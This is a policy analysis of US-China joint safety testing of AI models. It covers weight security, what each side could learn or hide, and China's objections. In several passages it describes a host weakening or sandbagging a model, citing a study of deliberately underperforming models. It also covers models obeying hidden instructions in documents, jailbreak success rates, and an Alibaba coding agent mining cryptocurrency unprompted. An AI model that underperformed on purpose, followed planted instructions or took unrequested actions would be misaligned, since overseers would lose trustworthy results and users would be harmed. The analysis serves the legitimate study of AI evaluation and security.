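For deeper access, the developer can put a copy of the model on a machine with no network connection, in a guarded room where no electronic devices are allowed in or out. This defence is strong but not perfect. One expert told RAND that automated checks on secret government networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, find about 300 unintended communications a year. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to breach isolated networks over 15 years. The developer would therefore have to inspect any test software before loading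 it, and wipe or destroy the machine's storage afterwards.

Escorts can stop visitors from plugging in devices or wandering off, but they have less control over what visitors see and hear, so the developer also has to choose the room and the staff carefully. The investigation at OpenAI shows how much visitors can learn without accessing the weights. Three researchers spent six days on the premises and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and METR agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. But OpenAI had good reason to trust these visitors, and it would probably show a rival government's team much less.

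Vetting is of limited use against foreign testers. RAND recommends screening employees every six months if they have access to the weights, but American and Chinese companies cannot properly investigate each other's officials. The host has to assume that the visitors report to an intelligence service. It can still choose and brief its own staff, and make sure that those who meet the visitors have no access to the weights.

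### Which tests would raise the risk

Sending a closed model's weights to a site the rival controls would greatly increase the risk of theft. The rival's government could copy them, and even if the host were honest, someone else might steal them. Secure enclaves might one day reduce this risk by hiding the weights from the machine's owner. Without them, the developer should assume that sending the weights means giving the model to the rival.

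Running the testers' software beside the weights, or letting the testers into the data centre, is also risky, but the developer can greatly reduce the danger by using an isolated machine and strictly limiting what leaves it. A visit to an ordinary office, where testers use a terminal that can only send queries, adds little risk to the weights. The greater concern during such a visit is what staff might tell the testers.

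Remote queries to an unreleased model should also add little risk if they pass through the same well-guarded gateway as paying customers' queries. The risk is greater if the developer hurriedly builds a separate service for testers and guards it less well. For very capable models, RAND advises against any separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring and limits, but testers often need a version without safeguards such as refusals and filters. The developer can switch these off while keeping the logs, the volume limits and the protection around the weights.

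Agreeing on test methods, running the same tests domestically, or querying a released model would hardly change the risk of theft. Testing an open-weight model would hardly change it either, because the weights are already public, but each side should still run the other's test software on a separate machine.

The risk also falls unevenly on the two countries. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open-weight. American testers can simply download those, but Chinese testers would need an American company's permission to access the weights of its best models.

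## What could each side learn about the other from a test?

Even if testers never access the model's weights and delete every answer it gives, they learn what the model can do, where it fails and how to get past its safeguards. The host learns from the questions the testers ask and the people they send. Because a safety test maps a model's capabilities, a host that agrees to one can limit how much detail the testers see but cannot prevent this kind of leak entirely.

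### What the test of Mythos Preview revealed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, The Star reported. The institute calls this pre-deployment testing, so the testing probably took longer than six days.

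The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

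The other tests took place in simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first look around to full control, and staff estimate that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

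A foreign analyst could do a lot with these few numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent. This estimate is rough, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance for five attempts could be anywhere from about 30 percent to near certainty. The institute also found that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, the most the test allowed, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

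Anyone could read these scores, but the testers also had records of each attempt, which can show which steps stopped the model, which methods it tried and how it recovered from mistakes. This information is intelligence, but it is also a good reason to hold a joint test, because a rival government could use it to work out which of its own networks to repair first.

Information from a test could help a rival plan against the host. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, raise this risk for track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between academics, former officials and company staff from different states. They suggest that if rivals know a country is strong in AI-assisted cyber defence, they might develop more sophisticated attacks or compete in ways that do not depend on hacking. Rivals would learn more from a test than from a conversation, because they could measure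 the ability themselves.

Testers could learn which stages of making a biological weapon the model can help with and where its advice is wrong. A rival could use this to judge the danger from terrorists who get hold of the model, but also to judge whether the model would help its own weapons scientists.

### Ways past the safeguards

Of all the findings from a test, a rival could probably make the most direct use of a method for defeating a model's safeguards. The British institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff report the problems to the developer, which tries to fix them.

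A rival's testers could report some of the ways they found around the model's safeguards and keep others secret. If any still worked after the model's release, their government could use them through an ordinary account to get help the model is meant to refuse.

Other weaknesses matter because businesses and governments build models into their own systems. If testers discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents it reads, they could try to take over any system that uses the model to read outside documents. Guest and Williams warn that if a country reveals that the AI in its critical infrastructure is not robust, rivals will know where to attack.

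### What the questions tell the host

A developer that is worried about copying will record every query, and the same log will show it most of the test.

Tests about weapons carry a serious risk of revealing the testers' secrets. To find out whether a model could help a weapons programme, testers have to ask about the steps that hold such programmes back, then check the answers against the correct ones. Their choice of questions shows which steps their experts consider difficult. The scoring guide, if the host sees it, shows what those experts know. A government may therefore classify a set of questions even if each one looks harmless.

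A realistic cyber test might use a software flaw that the testers' government has discovered and kept secret. Once the host has seen the test, it can repair the flaw in its own systems or exploit it in other people's. Bucknall and colleagues add that estimating how much AI-assisted hacking threatens a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would want to share with a rival.

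Testers can write private challenges, as the British institute did for o1. But the host can see them once they are used, unless some technical method hides them.

The questions may also reveal what the testers have seen in their own country's models. Guest and Williams observe that if a developer starts red-teaming for a particular danger, outsiders may conclude that its models could plausibly pose that danger. They could be wrong, since the developer may only be cautious. Still, if American testers asked a Chinese model hundreds of questions about one obscure technique in biology, Chinese officials would wonder what an unreleased American model had done.

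Some of this disclosure is desirable. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that US-Chinese talks should aim to show each side enough about what the other fears from AI and how it is managing the danger. A government could explain its fears in general terms while keeping its detailed questions secret. A joint test makes that harder because it needs specific questions to produce specific results.

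The host can also learn what the testers cannot measure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, discusses such limits openly. The longest task in the institute's main set of hacking tests would take a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time. A host that saw a rival's private tests could look for the same kind of ceiling, above which the rival cannot tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

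### How a test can improve the other side's models

Elicitation methods are useful outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have even put "think step by step" into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. An agent's performance also depends heavily on the testers' software. The British institute says that its software for the main hacking tests is deliberately simple and that the results understate what the models can do. Testers with better software might get more out of the host's model than the host can.

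The host would not receive the testers' program, but it could reconstruct some of it. Every query contains instructions the program assembled, and the host can see in the log how they change when something goes wrong. If the host helps the testers with its own prompts and tools, the testers learn its methods and can try them on models at home.

A developer can also use a scored test as a development target. Bucknall and colleagues raise this concern about tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer can use a numerical score to see whether it is getting closer to the ability it wants. A program can check thousands of attempts at a capture-the-flag challenge, and the developer can use the results for reinforcement learning. A range such as The Last Ones could be even more useful for training, because the developer can count the completed steps and reward an attempt that got halfway.

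A rival would probably gain little from seeing a test of common hacking skills, since a capable developer can find public challenges or write its own. It could gain much more from a test that took rare expertise to write. A developer with no weapons scientists, for example, would struggle to judge whether its model's advice on a weapon was correct, but it could use an automatically scored test to check. Two rivals could avoid most of this risk by sharing the general results of such a test and keeping the questions and scoring program private.

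### Altered models and hidden findings

Testers who query a model on someone else's servers have to trust that it is the right model. A dishonest host could supply an earlier, weaker version, or train the real one to do badly on certain subjects. It could also add hidden instructions or cut the time the model has to think. This could keep a military advantage secret or get a reassuring safety result for a dangerous model. Making a model look stronger than it is would be harder, though a host could try to impress a rival by giving the tested version far more computing power than usual.

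An experiment suggests that testers would often miss a weakened model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) describes a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The other team questioned the models, examined their internal signals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed. The researchers were interested in future models that might hide their abilities on their own, but they trained their examples to underperform, as a dishonest host might.

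After further training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the weakened models consistently performed at full strength. However, some models that had not been weakened also improved, so improvement did not prove tampering. The method also requires fine-tuning access, which a host afraid of copying would be reluctant to give. If the fine-tuning ran on the host's servers, the testers would have to trust the host to do it properly.

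A simpler check is to repeat the test through ordinary accounts after the model's release. A large jump in the scores would be suspicious, but it could have an innocent explanation. After its first report on Mythos Preview, the British institute received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April, so the institute's first scores came from a weaker model than the one already in use. Epoch AI adds that some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of the early version. Nobody seems to have accused Anthropic of deception, but the same mix-up between Washington and Beijing could easily lead to an accusation.

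A dishonest host could also use the model to spy on the testers. In an agent test, the host could insert commands into the model's output to explore the testers' machine, then read the results in the next query. Testers can guard against this by using an empty, isolated machine and reading the commands afterwards.

Testers can deceive the host as well. They might conceal a way past the safeguards so that their intelligence service can use it, or exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's release. The host's log is a good defence against both, because the host can rerun the testers' most successful prompts and compare the results with their report. The host could also plant a known weakness in the model and see whether the report mentions it, though testers who discovered this might reasonably complain that they had received an altered model.

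But an incomplete report does not prove bad faith. The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. Rival testers would also have legitimate reasons to hold back details, such as a working recipe. The two sides would need to agree beforehand which findings testers must report to the host, even if neither side publishes them.

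### What people give away

During a joint test, each side can see who answers the difficult questions, whom the others defer to and who can approve a change to the model. An intelligence service could use this to choose people to recruit or hack.

Western agencies say that Chinese intelligence services already look for such people. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of false job offers. Its bulletin *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, hosted by the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, describes Chinese military intelligence officers or their associates who pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) reports that Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims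 as "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

Hackers have also targeted AI specialists. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint said Chinese hackers had posed as AI experts, including a former White House official, and proposed joint projects before steering people to websites that steal passwords. The targets included experts on AI regulation and export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* that the hackers also impersonated an Anthropic employee. Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the infrastructure and the choice of targets. A joint test would give such hackers real names and projects to mention, making false invitations more convincing.

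The Economist reported in September 2026 that American officials accuse China of sending spies to track-two dialogues. The article, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), mentions the accusation in a single clause, without naming an official or giving an example. There seems to be no public evidence for the accusation and no Chinese reply to it. Participants told The Economist that the talks build understanding and prepare the way for official ones.

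The allegation is plausible, but it depends on what the officials mean by a spy. An intelligence officer with a false identity is very different from a professor who tells the government what he heard. Governments on both sides expect some reporting like the professor's, since unofficial talks could hardly influence policy without it. Some dialogues include officials openly. In August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society in Beijing, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

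Americans also value the talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without them, she said, Washington could no longer understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

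How much either side learns depends on how freely people speak. Guest and Williams think some participants might reveal secrets deliberately to build trust, while others might let them slip when discussing, for instance, which research their country is funding. Seth Center, who led the American team at the official talks in 2024, told The Economist that China's approach to diplomacy is heavily "scripted". Scripting frustrates negotiators but protects secrets. A joint test would be harder to script, because the testers need to talk to engineers who know the model well enough to explain a strange result. A government could send people who know less, but the testers would then have more trouble telling a real limit of the model from a fault in the test.

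## What does China fear from American testers?

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly what China would fear from American testers. But officials and state media have said a good deal about American models and motives, and about the loss of Chinese technology. Their statements suggest three objections to a joint test: the testers might look for weaknesses to attack, American talk of safety might be a way to keep China behind, and the results might show how far behind China is.

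### The intelligence chief's essay

The fullest recent statement from a senior security official is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. He published it in 中国网信 (*China Cyberspace*), the journal of the country's internet regulator. Chen called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

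Chen listed six dangers: political rumours made with AI, cyberattacks, spying and data leaks, foreign monopolies, disruption of government and society, and changes in warfare. The Chinese text, in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), does not mention foreign testers, but much of it is relevant to them.

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in hacking. He wrote that some countries can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also warned that Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign AI products. He accused certain countries of using "national security" as an excuse for blacklists, technology controls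 and closed-source systems that hold others back.

His remedies included stronger security reviews and a platform for monitoring AI risks, but he also promised to "promote technological exchanges", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not mention AI talks with the United States. The essay is good evidence of what his ministry wants Chinese officials to worry about, but it provides little evidence of what China would accept in a negotiation.

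### Weaknesses that testers could exploit

Bloomberg had reported the same worry about Mythos on 4 August. Its unnamed sources said officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar models as potential offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes. The officials were also preparing possible responses, including sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) gives a detailed account of the report, and now財經's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器* summarises it in Chinese. In July, two Reuters sources had also described Chinese fears that Washington might use Mythos against China. The fear is well established, since Chen later made a similar point under his own name.

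Chinese officials have a reason to distrust American testers, who could find a flaw in a Chinese model and keep it secret for American hackers to use. A tool like Mythos could then help the hackers with the rest of the break-in.

Chinese developers already let anyone download many of their models, which suggests that Beijing's greatest fear is not that foreigners will find flaws in them. Chinese authorities seem to have decided, at least so far, that spreading Chinese technology is worth that risk.

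Chinese officials may be growing less willing to let foreigners use the country's strongest models. In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones (carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The limits could cover both closed and open-weight models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system that would let developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing, but would bar them from publishing the most sensitive models or let them offer those models only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the experts' discussion.

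*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), an opinion article, describes these plans as a move towards requiring the most capable models to be closed. Reuters was more cautious, citing sources who said that officials were still discussing the scope, that the limits might apply only to future models, and that it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Other signs point towards openness. Caixin reported Chen's essay on the same day it reported that President Xi had proposed five initiatives to the BRICS group of emerging economies, including one on open-source AI.

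If Beijing does close its best models, American testers will need its permission to examine them, a job the Chinese government now keeps largely to itself. Martin notes that public AI services in China already have to pass a government security review and register before launch. MacCarthy adds that the authorities set up this system to control what AI models write, but could easily adapt it to test for dangerous abilities. Chinese regulators can therefore learn about a model before its release without American testers, although the Americans might know more about some of the dangers.

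### Safety as a pretext

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), reposted from Fortune, reports that many in China saw the idea as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

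Chinese officials have some grounds for this suspicion. In the same essay, Amodei argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. But he also argued that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. President Trump rejected the slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

But someone can want to win the race and still fear an accident. Chinese authorities do not treat the danger as an American invention. The day after Chen's essay appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. Alibaba has also had an incident in which a coding agent mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

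The two sides would probably argue about how the Americans used the results of a joint test. A bad score for a Chinese model could become evidence for banning it, and MacCarthy wrote in July that American officials were already moving towards barring government agencies and companies from using Chinese models. He wants the two countries to cooperate, but he also suggests that the United States require sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open-weight models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. A Chinese developer could reasonably see this as a trade barrier, even if the tests were fair.

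At the end of August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before any "substantive" AI talks, the United States would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account, which often signals official thinking, also wanted the two sides to decide together what counts as a real security threat and what is only technological competition (Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). Washington would struggle to provide that proof as long as its testing agreements with developers are voluntary. Agreeing on what to test and which results count as dangerous would be easier, and would address part of the complaint.

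### Chips and the fear of showing weakness

A country that is behind in AI has a particular reason to avoid an accurate test, because its rival would learn how far behind it is and in which skills. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it lags, according to an Economist article reposted by ChinaTechNews.

Hacking is probably the most sensitive of these skills now. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a cybersecurity company that supplies the Chinese government, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos. A joint test of hacking skills would show how far Chinese developers still have to go.

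The Economist also reports that China has often asked the United States to ease its export controls on chips as a condition for talking about AI. China probably has two reasons for this. One estimate puts its computing power at one-seventh of America's, so an agreement to restrain AI while the controls stayed in place could make the American advantage permanent. Beijing can also use the talks, which American officials want, to bargain for looser controls.

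An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that China may no longer feel it needs to link the two subjects, because its developers have released several impressive models since April. Benchmark scores partly support this. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals in October, compared with 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But an average over many benchmarks can hide a large gap in one skill, such as hacking.

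The adviser is a single unnamed source who said only that the policy may change. China did agree at the September summit to hold a regular AI dialogue, which would fit such a change. But the officials who prepared the summit discussed AI together with trade, so chips may still have been part of the bargaining.

### Keeping people and data at home

Chinese authorities have done more to control researchers' travel than to close models. According to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, notes that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether the rule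 covers the families of all restricted staff.

Both of Bloomberg's reports rely on unnamed sources, but some of the legal basis is public. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September. The rules let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country who have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

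The travel restrictions seem to be aimed mainly at emigration and foreign takeovers. Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In April, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. But the restrictions would also affect a joint test. The engineers who know a Chinese model best might need permission to attend a test abroad, and anyone who explained too much to the Americans could risk an exit ban if the authorities considered the information controlled technology. Holding the test in China would remove the need for travel permission but not the risk of an exit ban.

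Chinese authorities also worry about what their citizens type into American models. According to MacCarthy, they have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. In September, InternetUA relayed a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Claude.

Anthropic has given China reason to worry. On 10 September it alleged that people from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into Claude, in some cases through Chinese developers who routed their queries there. Anthropic could hardly have known this without examining what those people typed, and it could read Chinese testers' questions just as easily.

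### Chinese support for technical exchange

Several Chinese experts nevertheless want closer contact. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts, and clear rules on which AI incidents each side should report to the other. His colleague Zhou Bo wants a channel for AI crises and, if possible, common rules. Their remarks appeared in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) on the day Xi arrived in the United States for the September summit. China Daily is state-run, so Beijing presumably did not object to these ideas.

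Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that month that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because of "a growing need" for cooperation. The Economist reports that China also wants more of the unofficial talks that American officials distrust.

None of these remarks amounts to an invitation to test a closed Chinese model. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected the two sides to share some more information after the summit, but thought even a joint working group was unlikely. He said progress might need "some accident or crisis".

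### Where the two sides' fears match

MacCarthy calls the two countries' fears parallel. American officials restricted access to advanced models partly because they suspected that China could use them to attack American infrastructure, and Chinese officials fear the same kind of attack from the United States. Each side has also accused the other of stealing its models' abilities, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

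Copying seems to worry the Americans more than the Chinese. Chinese developers have little to lose from it once they have published a model's weights, and the commerce ministry in Beijing defends distillation as standard industry practice. This may change if China stops releasing the weights of its best models. At the meetings that Reuters described in July, officials discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under China's national security law.

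The two governments also disagree about what counts as a dangerous weakness. Chen put threats to political security first on his list. Beijing considers a prompt that makes a Chinese model write banned political material a security flaw, while American testers might not think it worth reporting. Testers who found such a prompt could also pass it to the Chinese government's critics.

China also complains about being shut out. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's public support for open AI with its private fear of a closed American model it cannot access. A joint test of Mythos could partly address that complaint, because Chinese experts would learn which kinds of attack to prepare for.

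## What would joint testing add to what rivals already learn?

Washington and Beijing already study each other's AI models without asking permission. The host of a joint test therefore gives up only the test's marginal intelligence value, which is what the rival learns from it and would not have learned otherwise. If foreign testers learn ten things, but could have learned nine from a paid account and the tenth from a published report, the marginal value is zero. That value is probably small for most models on sale, but it may be large for unreleased models, and the leading American developers now hold unreleased models much stronger than the ones they sell.

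### The other channels

A rival has at least six other ways to learn about a model. Nobody has published reliable figures for most of their costs and risks, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Channel | What it reveals | Cost to the rival | Delay | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' published reports | Scores, known dangers, sometimes the existence of unreleased models | Almost none | Days to months after the developer's own tests | None |
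| Open-weight downloads | Everything the model can do, and the weights | Computing time | Hours after release | Very low |
| Commercial accounts and resellers | Answers from the public version, with its safeguards | The price of the queries | Hours after release | Low for a small test, high for millions of queries |
| Hacking | Anything from query access to the weights | Low to very high | None, and possible before release | Moderate, often after weeks |
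| Insiders | Designs, code and plans, possibly the weights | Money, patience and the risk of a scandal | Months to years | Moderate, often late |
| Hiring | Know-how that people carry in their heads | High salaries | Months | High, but usually legal |
| Joint test of a released model | Much the same as a paid account | Showing the host its questions | Agreed with the host | Certain |
| Joint test of an unreleased model | Abilities and weaknesses that no customer has seen | Showing the host its questions, and probably a favour in return | Agreed with the host | Certain |

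Rivals can learn a good deal from published reports, even about models they cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. A foreign analyst could learn from public information alone that the model exists, roughly how strong it is, and that Anthropic has trouble measuring it.

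Commercial accounts are nearly as easy to use, since resellers relay queries even from countries where the developer does not sell its service. Developers notice very large campaigns. For example, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to Chinese companies, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an American study from October 2026. But developers would probably not notice 10,000 test questions spread over a few dozen accounts.

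### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American testing body, provides the best public evidence of how much a government can learn without a joint test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Chinese developers release the weights of most of these models, so CAISI does not need their agreement to test them.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI found these weaknesses by downloading the model, and they are the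 kind that opponents fear joint testing would expose.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. It never queried Z.ai's service, so the company had no log of CAISI's questions. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It queried the American models through cloud services, with some safeguards switched off for the capability tests. The scores below are percentages.

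| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21 | not available | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking challenges | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
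| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 75 | 74 | 79 | 83 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The Chinese models nearly match US models in mathematics, but are far behind in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. CAISI did this capability mapping without Chinese help.

CAISI also converts scores into a time lag, using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

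$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimates these scores from the results of many models, then looks for the older American model with the same ability. V4 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 matched models only two months old, so CAISI found a longer lag than the company's report showed.

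Testers can do some of this before they have the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, but found that it could not turn any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws into full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

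A downloaded model does not show how its developer trained it, what failed along the way, or what the developer is building next. Rivals would also learn less from downloads if Beijing adopted the limits on foreign access to its best models that officials discussed in July.

### The Mythos Preview leak

Closed models are harder to reach, but in April 2026 a few amateurs from a private online forum gained access to one of the most closely guarded, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and were still using it two weeks later. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

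One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online address from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up (Fortune (2026)). Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the group wanted to gather information about unreleased models. Anthropic later revoked the access and reported no other problems with its controls, according to a California state bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

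If a handful of hobbyists could do this, a state intelligence service can probably get query access to some restricted models too. That reduces what a joint test would add, though by less than it may seem. The group could query the model but did not get its weights, and it reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. Intruders have a reason to avoid questions about hacking or weapons, which may draw attention, while official testers can ask them thousands of times. An intelligence service also cannot rely on access gained through a lucky guess, since it may stop working the next day.

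### An insider at Google

Insiders tend to reveal different things than a test does. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, which prosecutors said he uploaded to a personal cloud account (Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

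A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

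The case is therefore weak evidence of state espionage, but good evidence of what one employee can take. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet it went on for about a year. A trained spy would presumably do better, and the public hears only about thieves who get caught.

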